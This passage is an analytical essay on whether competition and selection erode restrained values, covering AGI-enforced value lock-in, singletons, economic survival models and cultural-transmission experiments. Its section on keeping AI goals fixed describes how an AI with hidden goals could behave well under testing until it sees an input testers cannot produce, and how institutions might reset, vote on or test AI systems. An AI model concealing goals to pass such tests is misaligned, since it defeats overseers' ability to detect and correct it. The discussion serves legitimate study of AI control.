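Bostrom and Hanson both believe that values which make their holders less likely to survive or grow will lose out if selection has enough time to act. But Bostrom treats modern leisure and small families as a pleasant interval that competition may end, while Hanson treats them partly as signs that the interval has already gone on too long. Someone who accepts their shared premise but wants the interval to last has reason to fear both the future Bostrom describes, where AI systems that never rest replace us, and the one Hanson describes, where the Amish replace us.

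Bostrom and Hanson differ most sharply over a singleton, which Bostrom thinks might protect good values from competition. On Hanson's account, a singleton with one culture would be the most dangerous arrangement, because if its values went wrong, there would be no other culture to replace it.

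## The case that technology could hold values fixed

Hanson's worry about a singleton is most serious if the singleton could keep its values for a very long time. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue that future technology could make this possible. They assume that people have developed artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do all the relevant tasks at least as well and as cheaply as any human. They claim that institutions run by such systems could faithfully pursue any of a wide variety of values for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions.

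Lock-in here means a large fall in uncertainty about how some feature of the world will turn out in the long run. Values can be locked in while much else changes. For example, a society might keep rewriting its laws for a million years while the values of its powerful members stay within a narrow range.

Finnveden and his co-authors argue that stable goals are feasible, not that they are likely. They allow that almost nobody may want to build an institution whose goals they couldn't later change. They also think stability might require much less effort than the measures they describe.

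### Why past regimes didn't last

A world government would have no outsiders, at least on Earth, who could conquer or change it. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" was conquered after twelve years. The Aztec empire had existed for about a century when Spanish conquistadors and their local allies invaded. Outsiders can also change a country without conquering it. Japan had almost completely suppressed guns, but it rearmed after an American fleet arrived in 1853.

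Rulers also die, and their successors may have different ideas. The economist Bryan Caplan argues that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. But an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg suggests that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if people didn't age. Ending ageing would therefore do little to prolong most dictators' rule unless they could also prevent coups and invasions.

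New technology can favour new values. Farming brought larger groups together and probably made people more accepting of hierarchy, and the printing press helped Protestantism spread. Finnveden and colleagues expect such changes to stop once there is nothing important left to invent. These changes could stop sooner if one group became so dominant that no invention would let a weaker group overtake it.

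Finally, many governments have fallen to coups and revolutions, often because soldiers or police joined in or stood aside. Loyal AGI systems in those jobs would do neither. If technology can remove all these causes, the failures of past regimes are only weak evidence about future ones.

### Keeping a mind instead of a document

Writing preserves values better than memory does, but it leaves out a lot. Nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible what they think of a technology they never imagined. Finnveden and colleagues suggest storing values in a mind that can answer such questions.

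Suppose a treaty bans weapons of mass destruction, and two centuries later someone invents a device that kills nobody directly but shuts down every power station on a continent. A court deciding whether the ban covers the device would have only the treaty's wording. With AGI, the treaty's drafters could have spent years discussing borderline cases with an AI and then stored it. Their successors could start it up, describe the device and ask for a ruling. If mind uploading worked, the drafters could also have stored their own minds for their successors to consult.

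The stored judge would have to learn a lot about the two centuries since it was stored, and what it learned might change its values. To check for this, the institution could start many copies from the original state and give each the evidence in a different order. If their rulings depended on the order, something would have gone wrong. It could also have a well-informed copy summarise its reasoning for a copy that knew much less. If the less-informed copy was confident that the other had broken a rule it never wanted broken, that would be a sign of drift.

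Such a disagreement would not prove drift, because the better-informed judge might have learned something that would have changed the founders' minds too. Finnveden and colleagues accept that the line between drift and a proper response to new information depends on the goal. An institution that treated every such disagreement as drift would also reject some changes that its founders would have welcomed.

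### Copies and error correction

The stored mind also has to survive physically. Like Shulman's probes, it could rely on redundant copies, with the majority version used to correct the rest. Suppose each copy has a 1% chance of being corrupted in each period. With three copies, the majority fails if at least two are corrupted, which has a probability of 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.03%. With five copies, at least three must be corrupted, and the probability falls to about 0.001%. The table assumes that someone repairs the damaged copies at the end of every period.

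| Copies | Chance of failure in one period | Chance of failure within 1,000 periods |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | over 99.99% |
| 3 | 0.03% | 26% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 1% |
| 7 | 0.00003% | 0.03% |

Each extra pair of copies makes failure about thirty times less likely. Eleven copies would keep the chance of failure below 0.05% over a million periods. But without the repairs, after 69 periods each copy would have a 50% chance of being corrupted, and a majority vote would be no more reliable than a single copy.

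Engineers can do better than plain copying. The noisy-channel theorem, a result in information theory, implies that a long enough message can be protected from errors as reliably as anyone likes, using only a modest multiple of the original storage. Computers can also protect calculations by repeating each step several times on different hardware and passing on the most common answer.

The arithmetic assumes that errors are independent, meaning that damage to one copy doesn't make damage to the others more likely. A fire in a building that holds all five copies breaks this assumption, and so does a fault in their shared design. When a reader asked about storing data for a billion years, Finnveden replied that error correction won't help if a whole magnetic drive loses its magnetism. If an event that destroys every copy has a 0.1% chance of happening in each period, the chance of losing everything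 within 1,000 periods is at least 63%, however many copies there are.

Finnveden and colleagues therefore propose keeping copies all over the Earth, and eventually in space, and replacing any that are damaged or lost. Only a worldwide catastrophe or a deliberate attack could then destroy them all.

### From storing values to acting on them

An AI that runs a government has to keep learning about new people, laws and machines, and this learning could change its goals. Error correction can't prevent that, because it only ensures that the AI's program runs as written.

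How hard it is to prevent drift depends on whether an AI's goals are separate from the rest of its mind. If they are stored in a separate file that learning never alters, the institution only has to keep that file safe. In an online discussion of the paper, a reader suggested that lock-in would then happen by default, without any special institution. Finnveden agreed that this would make most of the paper's material on drift irrelevant, but he had mostly been imagining an AI whose goals are not separate. Human values seem to be spread across many intuitions, habits and patterns of thought, and an AGI's values might be too.

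To guard against value drift, Finnveden and colleagues would give as little power as possible to AI systems that have been learning for a long time. The institution could reset an AI to a tested state after each task. An AI researcher would need more experience than these resets allow, so copies that had spent much less time on the subject could approve each new design. Many AI systems with slightly different backgrounds could vote on especially important decisions.

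Voting corrects random drift, but copies of an AI are much less likely to fail independently than damaged disks are. An argument that misleads one AI may well mislead every copy of it. If 1% of cases contain such an argument, a majority vote of five copies will go wrong in about 1% of cases, rather than the 0.001% expected if their errors were independent. Finnveden and colleagues claim only that voting can remove drift that is effectively random.

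They hope testing would catch the rest. Testers could put copies of an AI through many simulated crises and examine its internal computations for signs of disloyalty. But an AI with hidden goals might behave well until it saw something the testers couldn't produce, such as the factors of a particular very large number. To guard against this, the institution would need to supervise any AI that received such an input, or understand the AI's mind well enough to find the hidden goal beforehand.

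Bostrom is more doubtful that an advanced society could prevent drift in this way. He agrees that error-correcting codes could make copying mistakes negligible, and that engineers could encrypt a self-replicating machine's instructions so that almost any random change would destroy the machine. But new goals can also emerge as a mind matures, gains abilities or combines its modules with those of other minds. An upload could appoint an unmodified copy of itself to undo changes it would not have approved of, but Bostrom thinks preventing all dangerous changes may be infeasible or require a completely static society.

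Finnveden and colleagues describe similarly extreme measures. A sufficiently cautious institution could keep its AI systems away from troublesome arguments, ban philosophical inquiry, or halt technological progress. Even incoherent values could then last, because nobody would be free to examine them.

A further difficulty is that small risks add up when an AI repeatedly rewrites itself, an argument by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky that Tomasik quotes in *Will Future Civilization Eventually Achieve Goal Preservation?* If each rewrite had a one in a hundred million chance of corrupting the AI's goals, the AI would have about a 0.005% chance of getting through a billion rewrites safely. Yudkowsky proposes that the AI prove each rewrite correct. Tomasik thinks this would be extremely difficult for systems like today's, which learn in ways that people often can't interpret.

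All of this also assumes that developers can give an AGI the goals they intend, which is still an unsolved problem. Finnveden and colleagues think a dominant institution would face an easier version of it, because the institution would need only human-level systems and could ban competing AI while it spent as long as necessary checking its own. They consider it more likely than not that such an institution could practically eliminate internal drift, but they don't claim to have ruled out every cause.

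### Disasters and rebels

The philosopher Toby Ord has estimated the risk of human extinction or permanent collapse from natural disasters at about 1 in 10,000 this century. At that rate, the chance of at least one such disaster in a million years would be about 63%. A stable institution would therefore have to be much sturdier than human civilisation. Finnveden and colleagues think it could be, because asteroids and volcanoes threaten the whole world mainly by filling the air with dust, which blocks sunlight and kills plants. AI systems running on nuclear power could continue without it. The Earth will become uninhabitable for complex life in the next billion years or two, so the institution would eventually have to spread to other solar systems.

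The institution would also have to deal with people who wanted to overthrow it. At the extreme, it could assign a loyal AI to watch each person. In 2022 it cost about $10 an hour to rent roughly as much computing power as a human brain may use, and Finnveden and colleagues expect the price to fall. They suspect much less surveillance would be enough, because the institution might only have to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, forming a rival power or leaving for unclaimed parts of space. They are most uncertain about hacking, since an attack on a highly centralised world might do damage everywhere at once.

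The institution could meet alien civilisations as powerful as itself, though probably not for billions of years. Aliens aside, Finnveden and colleagues think it more likely than not that a society could be stable for a trillion years. They think their arguments fairly robustly support a probability of at least 20%.

### Why Bostrom thinks it takes a singleton

Their argument assumes an institution that already has uncontested military and economic power. Without that power, perfect copying would not be enough to hold values fixed, because it would bring the transmission term in the Price equation to zero, but the selection term could still be large. Tomasik quotes Hanson making much the same point, that AI systems may drift much less internally if their goals are small, well-insulated parts of their code, but their values should still drift through competition.

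Bostrom therefore looks for ways to change which agents succeed. A government could ban the practices that make ruthless agents more productive, such as outsourcing most of one's mind. He thinks a ban would be wasteful, because outsourcing may be by far the best way to do some jobs. Taxing outsourcing and subsidising minds that keep their consciousness and hobbies would be more efficient. The ruthless agents could still do useful work, and the tax would only have to be high enough for the others to thrive.

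In a hypothetical country, people who never rest earn 10% a year on their wealth, people with hobbies earn 8%, and each group owns half the country's wealth. If the country taxes the first group 1% of its wealth each year and gives the money to the second, both groups' wealth grows by 9% a year, and the hobbyists keep their half indefinitely.

Now suppose that a neighbouring country has no hobbyists and grows by 10% a year. If the two economies start out equal, the neighbour's is about 2.5 times as large after a century and nearly ten times as large after 250 years. The tax has protected the hobbyists from competition with their fellow citizens, but selection now acts between the two countries, and the first may eventually have to abolish the tax to keep up.

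Bostrom concludes that only a singleton could control evolution, because it has no rivals to fall behind. A singleton could be a conventional world government, but it could also be a superintelligent machine, a stable alliance, or even a shared moral code that people enforce on one another. It could allow experiments, since it could step in later if one turned out badly. If it settled space, it could give every colonist a basic desire to obey its laws and to pass that desire on.

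Karnofsky, in *Weak point in “most important century”*, agrees that competition between societies is the cause of change that technology is least likely to remove. Ageing, natural disasters and a government's limited control over its own people look easier to deal with. But he suggests that military competition could end without one power ruling everyone. The leading powers might divide up the galaxy and bind themselves to leave each other alone, or settlements in space might be much easier to defend than to attack.

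An agreement among all the leading powers might count as a singleton on Bostrom's broad definition, so easy defence is a better counterexample. If no one could take the first country's territory, that country could keep its tax and its hobbyists while its neighbour grew richer, although it might get a smaller share of any unclaimed resources.

### Will values settle, and when?

Tomasik compares a civilisation's values to a golf ball rolling about at random. Given enough time, the ball will probably fall into a hole and stay there until something knocks it out. Karnofsky argues similarly that a society that doesn't want lock-in has many chances to change its mind, while one that wants it could make it permanent in just a few years.

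The argument depends on how hard it is to escape lock-in. Suppose a society has a 1% chance of entering lock-in each century. If a locked-in society also has a 1% chance of escaping each century, civilisation will spend about half of the long run locked in. If the chance of escape is only 0.01%, it will spend about 99% of the long run locked in.

The argument also leaves open which values will win. Tomasik leans towards thinking that preserving goals is pretty hard, and expects much drift before anyone manages it. He imagines a small mammal 50 million years ago that notices tails getting longer and predicts that they will do so forever. He thinks we may be making the same mistake when we expect the growth of compassion over the past few centuries to continue. Digital minds could even make drift faster at first, since a program is much easier to edit than a brain. It would be surprising if,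 out of all the creatures that have lived on Earth, we were the ones whose values lasted for billions of years.

The philosopher William MacAskill thinks lasting influence could begin much sooner. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), he argues that this century could bring AGI-enforced constitutions, rulers who never die, and people who can choose exactly what their descendants, or their own future selves, will value. Two rival countries could each use AGI to enforce a treaty. He expects the variance in the value of the future, a measure of how much better or worse it might turn out, to fall by about a third this century, mostly because of events other than human extinction or an AI takeover. The figure is his judgement, and he is not confident that any of these events will happen.

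MacAskill points out that rulers wouldn't need perfect stability from the start. A government that was secure for ten years could use them to secure the next twenty, and those to secure the next forty. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

It would work only if the risks fell fast enough. If the government's chance of losing power started at 10% and halved at each stage, it would have about an 81% chance of lasting indefinitely. If the risk stayed at 10% per stage, it would have only a 35% chance of surviving ten stages, or about 10,000 years. It would almost certainly fall eventually, so rulers would have to solve the problem of drift rather than postpone it.

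Karnofsky is "far from confident" in his reasoning about lock-in, which he calls one of the less developed parts of his case that this may be the most important century. He also considers two other futures: competition might fill the galaxy with minds that do little except strive for resources, or people might deliberately preserve enough diversity and freedom to keep the future open. He thinks this century will matter enormously if it determines which of these futures we get, even if nobody locks anything in.

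### What control could cost

Tyranny is the most obvious danger of the restraint on competition that Carlsmith favours. An authority that prevents power-maximising agents from arising has to decide which new minds are dangerous before they have done anything wrong. Carlsmith compares this to the Greek myth of Cronus, who ate his children because of a prophecy that they would overthrow him. People who favour central control tend to picture the version they would choose, but they may get a much worse one.

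MacAskill thinks someone who became dictator of the world would be more likely than the average person to be sadistic or psychopathic. A dictator could avoid ever hearing an opposing view. A regime that designed its citizens to support it wouldn't need to watch them.

Control could also cause stagnation. Carlsmith mentions guilds and monopolies, which can become worse at their work while keeping competitors out. A world with one authority might become incompetent and uniform, and stop exploring. Carlsmith also questions whether anyone could suppress harmful competition completely, since selection acts at many levels at once. He accepts that a civilisation weakened by the effort would probably lose if it later met aliens who had never restrained themselves.

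Mistakes about values could become permanent too. MacAskill recalls the physicist Max Planck's view that science advances as older scientists die and younger ones with better ideas replace them. Moral progress may partly work the same way. If rulers in 1700 could have chosen the values of every later generation, many would presumably have chosen values that permitted slavery.

Some of the methods could themselves be morally wrong. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that repeatedly resetting and testing minds would raise severe ethical problems if done to humans, and that AI systems might matter morally too. It might be possible to design minds that these procedures wouldn't harm, but an unscrupulous institution would have little reason to do so.

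They also point out that a complete lack of stability is dangerous. Liberal democracy might not survive in the long run without some protection, and a society open to every change could be taken over by someone who would lock in terrible values. They suggest making an institution stable against everything except a few approved sources of change, such as democratic votes and moral reflection. This could avoid many of the worst mistakes, provided that the institution didn't also design the voters, since citizens built to agree with its founders could keep voting without changing anything.

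## Does restraint lose? Models and experiments on selection

The five views disagree partly about facts: whether restraint slows growth, how faithfully groups can pass on their goals, whether commitments to honesty or caution can survive competition with rivals who don't share them, and how strongly selection still acts on the values of whole societies. The first question is the easiest to study with models and experiments, and the answer depends heavily on the kind of restraint.

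### A bet that favours moderate caution

Suppose a gambler can stake any fraction f of her wealth, round after round, on an even-money bet that she wins 60% of the time. Each win multiplies her wealth by 1 + f, and each loss multiplies it by 1 − f. Over many rounds she wins about 60% of her bets, so her wealth typically changes each round by a factor of

(1 + f)^0.6 × (1 − f)^0.4

| Stake | Typical growth per round | Average growth per round | Typical result of 100 rounds, starting with 1 |
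|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5% | 2% | 4.5 |
| 20% | 2.0% | 4% | 7.5 |
| 40% | −0.2% | 8% | 0.8 |
| 100% | bankruptcy | 20% | 0 |

A stake of 20% gives the fastest typical growth. In *Market Competition and Selection*, a survey of research on which firms and investors survive, Blume and Easley (2007) call the strategy that maximises this growth the Kelly rule. Gamblers who stake 40% do better on average, but only because a few win enormous sums while most lose money. Staking everything gives the highest average, but it bankrupts 92% of gamblers within five rounds.

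If wealth stands for a group's size, selection here works against timid groups as well as reckless ones. If two groups start with equal wealth and one stakes 10% while the other stakes 20%, the more cautious group will typically have about 38% of their combined wealth after 100 rounds and less than 1% after 1,000.

How much caution is best depends on the odds and on whether losses come all at once. If the gambler won only 55% of the time, her best stake would be 10%, and staking 20% would gain her nothing. At the original odds, an organisation with 1,000 branches that each made a separate bet and shared the proceeds after every round could stake everything and still grow by close to 20% per round, because about 600 branches would win each time. The example supports caution about risks that could ruin the whole group at once, but not about risks that the group can spread.

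### Do markets select for good judgement?

Milton Friedman and other economists argued that competition would leave only firms that behave as if they were maximising profits. Armen Alchian had made a weaker claim in 1950, that firms only have to do better than their actual competitors. He wrote that "the award goes to the relatively fastest, even if all the competitors loaf." If every firm in an industry is equally restrained, restraint puts none of them at a disadvantage until a less restrained firm enters.

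Even the stronger claim doesn't imply that selection favours taking as much as possible now. Blume and Easley describe a 1999 model by Dutta and Radner in which owners decide how much of a firm's earnings to keep and how much to pay themselves. A firm that maximises the expected value of its payments to owners keeps only a limited reserve, which a run of losses eventually exhausts, so other rules give a firm a better chance of surviving. In Blume and Easley's own 2002 model, inefficient firms can even drive out efficient ones, because changes in the mix of firms alter prices, and therefore which firms are most profitable.

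*Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?* (Sandroni, 2000) summarises a more precise result about investors, which Blume and Easley published in 1992. If all investors save at the same rate, those who maximise the expected logarithm of their next outcome (in effect, the Kelly rule) end up with all the wealth. If nobody follows that rule, the investors who predict best may not win. A perfectly rational investor with a different attitude to risk can lose everything to an irrational one whose wealth grows faster.

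Attitudes to risk stop affecting survival if investors also choose how much to save and can trade claims on every possible future event (what economists call complete markets). Blume and Easley (2006) showed in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* that survival then depends only on patience and the accuracy of beliefs. For example, an investor who is certain that a coin is fair will sell his claims on futures in which it keeps landing heads 60% of the time, because he thinks those futures are impossible. If the coin is biased that way, his share of wealth shrinks toward zero.

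Patience can make up for bad judgement. Suppose Ann knows that the coin lands heads 60% of the time, and Ben thinks it is fair. In the simplest version of the model, Ben's mistake costs him about 2.0% per round relative to Ann, so he eventually loses everything if they are equally patient. But if Ann values consumption next round at 95% of consumption now, and Ben values it at 98%, his patience more than makes up for his mistake, and Ann eventually loses everything. By the same reasoning, a very patient religious order with some false beliefs might outlast a better-informed but less patient rival.

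However, real markets are incomplete, since nobody can buy insurance against most of what might happen in the next century. Blume and Easley show that in incomplete markets, optimists may push the price of an asset so high that sensible investors save less and spend more today. That is the right decision at those prices, but it eventually drives the sensible investors out of the market. Coury found that incomplete markets select for a range of beliefs, including some that never converge on the truth, however patient the investors are. Blume and Easley also note that even in complete markets, the conditions in these papers are necessary for long-run survival but don't guarantee it. So markets do not reliably eliminate overconfident investors, and a cautious group can't assume that accurate beliefs will ensure its survival.

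### The most patient end up with the capital

In 1928 the economist Frank Ramsey conjectured that society would eventually divide into two classes, "the thrifty enjoying bliss and the improvident at the subsistence level." His conjecture is the best-known theoretical support for Christiano's claim that selection favours patience.

Suppose three households discount the future at 3%, 4% and 5% a year. While savings earn 6%, all three save, and the return falls as they accumulate capital. Once it drops below 5%, the least patient household no longer finds saving worthwhile and starts to spend its capital. The second household does the same below 4%. When the return reaches 3%, the most patient household is content to keep what it has, which by then is all the capital, and the others live on their wages. Discount rates of 3% and 3.1% would eventually have the same effect.

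Robert Becker proved in 1980 that this is the only steady state if people cannot borrow. Truman Bewley showed that if people can borrow against their future wages, the impatient eventually consume nothing.

A steady state is useful as a forecast only if the economy reaches it. Mitra and Sorger (2013), in *On Ramsey's conjecture*, proved that it does when people can adjust their saving continuously, and that from some finite date on, the most patient household owns all the capital. When people make decisions at separate dates, such as once a year, the economy may not reach the steady state. Researchers have found examples in which the economy cycles or behaves chaotically, impatient households never lose their capital for good, or the most patient household repeatedly runs out of capital.

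All these households live forever, foresee prices perfectly and never become less patient. In *Heterogeneous time preference and the distribution of wealth*, Andolfatto and Redekop (1998) instead assume that a fixed fraction of people die in each period, and that each heir receives the family fortune but draws a new level of patience at random. A patient woman may build a fortune that her impatient son then spends. The patient are still richer on average, but they never end up with all the wealth. The theorem is therefore subject to the problem of unreliable inheritance that Christiano described.

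Population growth and policy can also prevent one type from owning everything. Bouché and Pakhnin (2025), in *Heterogeneous Patience, Population Growth, and Wealth Accumulation*, modelled an economy where new people keep arriving with no capital. Depending on conditions, either the most patient own everything or less patient people keep some capital too. Public debt, a tax on wages or a subsidy for capital can move the economy from the first outcome to the second.

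There is some historical evidence that selection has made people more patient. Real interest rates worldwide fell from around 11–12% in the fourteenth century to 2–3% today. Stefanski and Trew (2022), in *Selection, Patience, and the Interest Rate*, argue that patient parents had more surviving children, who inherited their patience, so each generation was a little more willing to save. They note that rising life expectancy can't explain the long decline, because life expectancy was flat until the nineteenth century. In their model, which takes the distribution of patience from a modern international survey, selection accounts for most of the fall in interest rates. In the published version (Stefanski and Trew, 2024), they state this more strongly, calling selection alone the key.

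This account is plausible, but it mostly shows that selection could have been strong enough. Studies in Denmark and Bangladesh find that patience runs in families, and German survey data link patience with having more children. But the main model assumes that children inherit their parents' patience perfectly, and nobody measured the patience of medieval families directly.

Ramsey's result is partly encouraging for Bostrom's hobbyists. The patient household eventually enjoys its wealth, because once the return has fallen to 3% it spends everything it earns. But the model includes nobody who wants capital for its own sake. One of Carlsmith's power-maximising agents would keep saving instead of consuming and push the return below 3%, and the patient household would then spend down its capital, as the less patient households had.

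### When others can see what you want

Many kinds of restraint involve other people, such as declining to cheat a partner or start a fight. Whether such restraint benefits the person who shows it depends on how others respond. Economists model this by assuming that people act on their preferences and that material success determines which preferences spread. Alger and Weibull (2018) survey the results in *Evolutionary Models of Preference Formation* and ask when selection favours people who care only about their own material payoff.

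Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari introduced the approach in 1992 with a simple game. Players knew each other's preferences, and a preference for reciprocity was stable. A different game shows why this knowledge matters. Two strangers meet once. They get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheat gets 4 and the other gets nothing.

Suppose 99% of a population always cheat, and the other 1% cooperate with each other but cheat everyone else. If people can see each other's preferences, the cooperators get an average payoff of 1.01 and the cheats get 1.00, so the cooperators spread. If people cannot see each other's preferences, the cooperators have to cooperate with everyone. Their average payoff is then 0.02, against 1.03 for the cheats, and they die out.

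Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya proved more general results in 2007, for two-player games with a finite number of options. A stable population behaves as if everyone were materially selfish when preferences are hidden. If preferences are visible, a population can be stable only if its behaviour gives people the highest payoff they could get by all behaving alike. This second result supports Millidge's argument if future agents can inspect each other's goals.

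Visible preferences can also help bullies. Alger and Weibull give an example in which two people compete for a resource worth 4. Two peaceful people split it equally, an aggressive person takes all of it from a peaceful one, and two aggressive people lose 1 each. A selfish but flexible person will give way to someone she knows will always fight. The fighters therefore spread until they make up about 77% of the population. Both types then get an average of about 0.15. They would get 2 if everyone were peaceful, and about 0.67 if everyone were selfish but flexible.

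Something similar can happen between firms, according to a 1987 model by Chaim Fershtman and Kenneth Judd. Suppose two firms make the same product, each unit costs 4 to make, and the price is 16 minus their total output. If both maximise profits, each makes 4 units and earns 16. If one firm visibly rewards its manager for sales as well as profits, so that he makes 6 units, the other firm's best response is to make only 3. The first firm then earns 18 and the second earns 9. But if both firms choose their managers' incentives this way, each makes 4.8 units and earns about 11.5. So even when profit decides which firm wins, a firm that puts some weight on size for its own sake can beat one that pursues only profit. If both firms do this, they each earn less than if both had pursued only profit.

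The task also affects which traits selection favours. Alger and Weibull found that visible altruism does well when one person's effort makes the other's more productive, as when a team hunts large animals. Spite does better when one person's effort makes the other's less productive, as when people gather scarce berries.

These results assume that people see preferences perfectly or not at all, and researchers know less about the cases in between. If people benefit from looking trustworthy, they may also benefit even more from looking trustworthy while cheating. Some economists think blushing and uncontrollable anger are hard to fake and so are reliable signs of what people want. A group that hopes to benefit from its restraint needs a similar signal that its rivals can't easily imitate.

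### When like meets like

Restraint can also survive among people whose preferences are hidden, if restrained people meet each other more often than they would by chance. Suppose that holding back lowers a person's payoff by 1 and raises her partner's by 3. Let σ be the chance that a restrained person's partner is restrained, minus the chance that an unrestrained person's partner is. The average payoff of restrained people then exceeds that of unrestrained people by 3σ − 1, so restraint spreads if σ is above one third.

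Siblings meet this condition easily. If one parent passes a rare trait to half the children, a child with the trait has a 50% chance of sharing it with a given sibling, and σ is one half. Geography, language and religion can have a similar effect, because people tend to deal with others like themselves.

In 2013 Alger and Weibull worked out which preferences selection favours in such a population. They allowed for almost any preference, and the one that stood out was a mixture of selfishness and a moral rule. If π(x, y) is the material payoff from doing x when one's partner does y, a person with these preferences maximises

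(1 − κ) × π(x, y) + κ × π(x, x)

The first part is her actual payoff. The second is the payoff she would get if her partner acted as she does, which resembles Kant's test of asking whether everyone could act as you do. The number κ is the weight she gives the second part. Alger and Weibull proved that the stable value of κ equals σ. Selection therefore favours pure selfishness in a large population that mixes at random. The more often individuals meet others of their own type, the more moral the stable preferences are.

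The result is encouraging because it holds even if people don't recognise each other and groups don't compete, but it depends on the pattern of meetings lasting. People whose morality suited a village where σ was one half would be too trusting in a city where σ was close to zero, and selection there would favour less moral newcomers.

Another of Alger and Weibull's models also complicates Millidge's claim that harsh competition made people kind. In it, adult siblings produce food and can share it when one of them has bad luck. Sharing does more for survival in harsh environments, but the stable level of altruism is lower there. People in harsh environments work harder, so a slightly selfish sibling can count on a generous one to have food and share it. Hardship can therefore make exploiting restrained people more rewarding, even as it makes restraint more useful.

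### Speed at the edge of a population

Biologists have tested something close to Hanson's race for empty space, with animals and plants instead of colonists. Cane toads, brought to Australia in 1935 to control beetles, advanced about 10 kilometres a year in the first few decades and more than 50 by the early 2000s. In 2006 Ben Phillips and colleagues reported that the first toads to reach a new area had longer legs than later arrivals, and that longer-legged toads moved faster.

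The toads probably evolved to move faster because the fastest reach the front first and breed mainly with each other, and their offspring start from further ahead. They also find more food and fewer competitors there. Greater speed can evolve this way even if it gives no advantage in settled areas. But the toads face different climates and landscapes as they spread, so we can't tell from their history alone how much of the acceleration came from evolution.

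In a 2016 experiment, Jennifer Williams, Bruce Kendall and Jonathan Levine measured how evolution affects the spread of *Arabidopsis thaliana*, a small plant that biologists often study. They let populations spread along rows of pots for six generations. In some populations, the plants that reached the front produced the next generation there. In the others, the researchers replaced each generation with plants from the original mix, keeping their numbers and positions the same but preventing evolution. The evolving populations spread 11% further than the others where the habitat was continuous and 200% further where the gaps between patches were widest.

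This result supports Hanson's claim that expansion selects for whatever keeps colonists at the front, and shows that it can happen in a few generations. The large effect of gaps is especially relevant to space, where the gaps are enormous. But the plants competed for only six generations, and they didn't have to destroy the places they left behind to spread quickly. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence that colonists would use up everything they own, and it doesn't show what would happen behind the front after it moved on.

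### Restraint among neighbours

The biologist Benjamin Kerr and colleagues studied restraint directly in 2006, using bacteria and a virus that kills them. They grew the bacteria in 96-well plates, and a robot regularly moved small amounts of liquid containing bacteria and viruses between wells. These migrants could come only from neighbouring wells in some populations and from any well in others.

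Two kinds of virus evolved. "Rapacious" viruses displaced "prudent" ones when they shared a well, but prudent viruses produced more offspring when they had a well to themselves. Prudent viruses came to dominate when migration was local, and rapacious viruses evolved when migrants could come from anywhere. The pattern of migration was enough to determine whether restraint survived, without any foresight or agreement.

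An invented example shows how mixing can have such a large effect. Suppose a site with only restrained founders sends out 100 colonists. In a site with even one unrestrained founder, the unrestrained take over, and the site sends out only 40 colonists, all unrestrained. Every site then empties, and new founders arrive at random from all the colonists.

Restrained colonists rise from 10% of the total to over 90% in five generations if each site has one founder, but fall from 90% to less than 1% in eight generations if each site has three. With two founders per site, restraint takes over if more than two thirds of colonists are restrained at first, and dies out if fewer are. A restrained majority above that threshold can keep out a few unrestrained newcomers, but if its share ever falls below two thirds, selection will not restore it.

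Besides separation, the example requires that unrestrained groups do worse because of their own behaviour, and that sites become vacant so that colonists from more productive sites can settle them. If unrestrained groups could move on after ruining a site, as Hanson's colonists do, their low output there might not stop them from spreading. If no site ever emptied, restrained groups would have nowhere to send their extra colonists.

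Human groups sometimes meet these conditions. A fishing village that limits its catch can benefit from the fish it leaves if only its own members fish nearby. Selection may then favour villages with sensible limits over neighbours that have emptied their waters. But if boats from any port can arrive, catch the remaining fish and leave, the village has given up part of its catch for the visitors' benefit.

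## How faithfully can a group pass on its goals?

A fishing village can have every reason to limit its catch and still lose the rule if the next fishers never learn it. This loss falls under the transmission term of the Price equation. Psychologists have studied it by forming very small groups in the laboratory and replacing their members one at a time.

### Planted traditions

A stationary point of light in a dark room seems to move. Because the movement isn't real, people can't measure it, and those who estimate it aloud rely heavily on each other. In 1961, the psychologists Jacobs and Campbell used this illusion to start a false tradition. Left to themselves, people guessed that the light moved about 4 inches. Jacobs and Campbell added confederates who claimed to see it move 15 or 16 inches, then replaced them one by one with real participants, who in turn taught later arrivals. MacNeil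 and Sherif describe and extend this experiment in *Norm change over subject generations as a function of arbitrariness*.

The estimates fell sharply toward 4 inches in all four versions of the experiment. Jacobs and Campbell had thought that their strongest version, with three confederates in a group of four, might create a tradition that lasted undiminished, but the number of confederates made little clear difference. They attributed the decline to each newcomer guessing slightly lower than the people he learned from, and so slightly closer to what he would have guessed alone.

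MacNeil and Sherif suspected that the planted norm had been too strange to last. It was far from the natural estimate and spanned only an inch, whereas people's natural guesses span about 7 inches. They planted two broader norms in groups of four high-school students. Confederates gave estimates between 9 and 15 inches in some groups and between 15 and 21 inches in others. One member left after every 30 rounds of guessing.

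| Generation after the last confederate left | Newcomer's guesses inside the 9–15 inch norm | Group's median guess (inches) | Newcomer's guesses inside the 15–21 inch norm | Group's median guess (inches) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93% | 11.2 | 55% | 16.5 |
| 2 | 82% | 10.5 | 23% | 12.5 |
| 4 | 70% | 9.5 | 5% | 7.7 |
| 8 | 25% | 7.5 | 0% | 6.0 |

If the longest-serving member left each time, nobody in the fourth generation had ever met a confederate, yet most guesses in the moderate groups still followed the planted norm. By then, the groups that had learned the more extreme norm were closer to the natural estimate than the moderate groups were. A founder who sets too extreme a goal may therefore have less lasting influence than one who sets a moderate goal. However, each condition had only two groups, and by the eighth generation the differences in median guesses were no longer statistically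 significant.

In 1971 Weick and Gilfillan tried the method on a task with a right answer. Without talking to each other, three players each had to offer a number from 0 to 10 so that the numbers added up to a target. At least 25 procedures would work. The experimenters gave some groups an easy procedure and others a complicated one, and taught each newcomer his group's procedure. By the fourth generation, the groups with complicated procedures had replaced them with easier ones. The easy procedures lasted through all eleven generations, although other procedures would have been just as easy.

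So an arbitrary rule can last if it works about as well as the alternatives, but a rule that is a nuisance to follow may die out even if it is formally taught. Non-maximising commitments may therefore be hard to pass on, since they are often a nuisance to keep.

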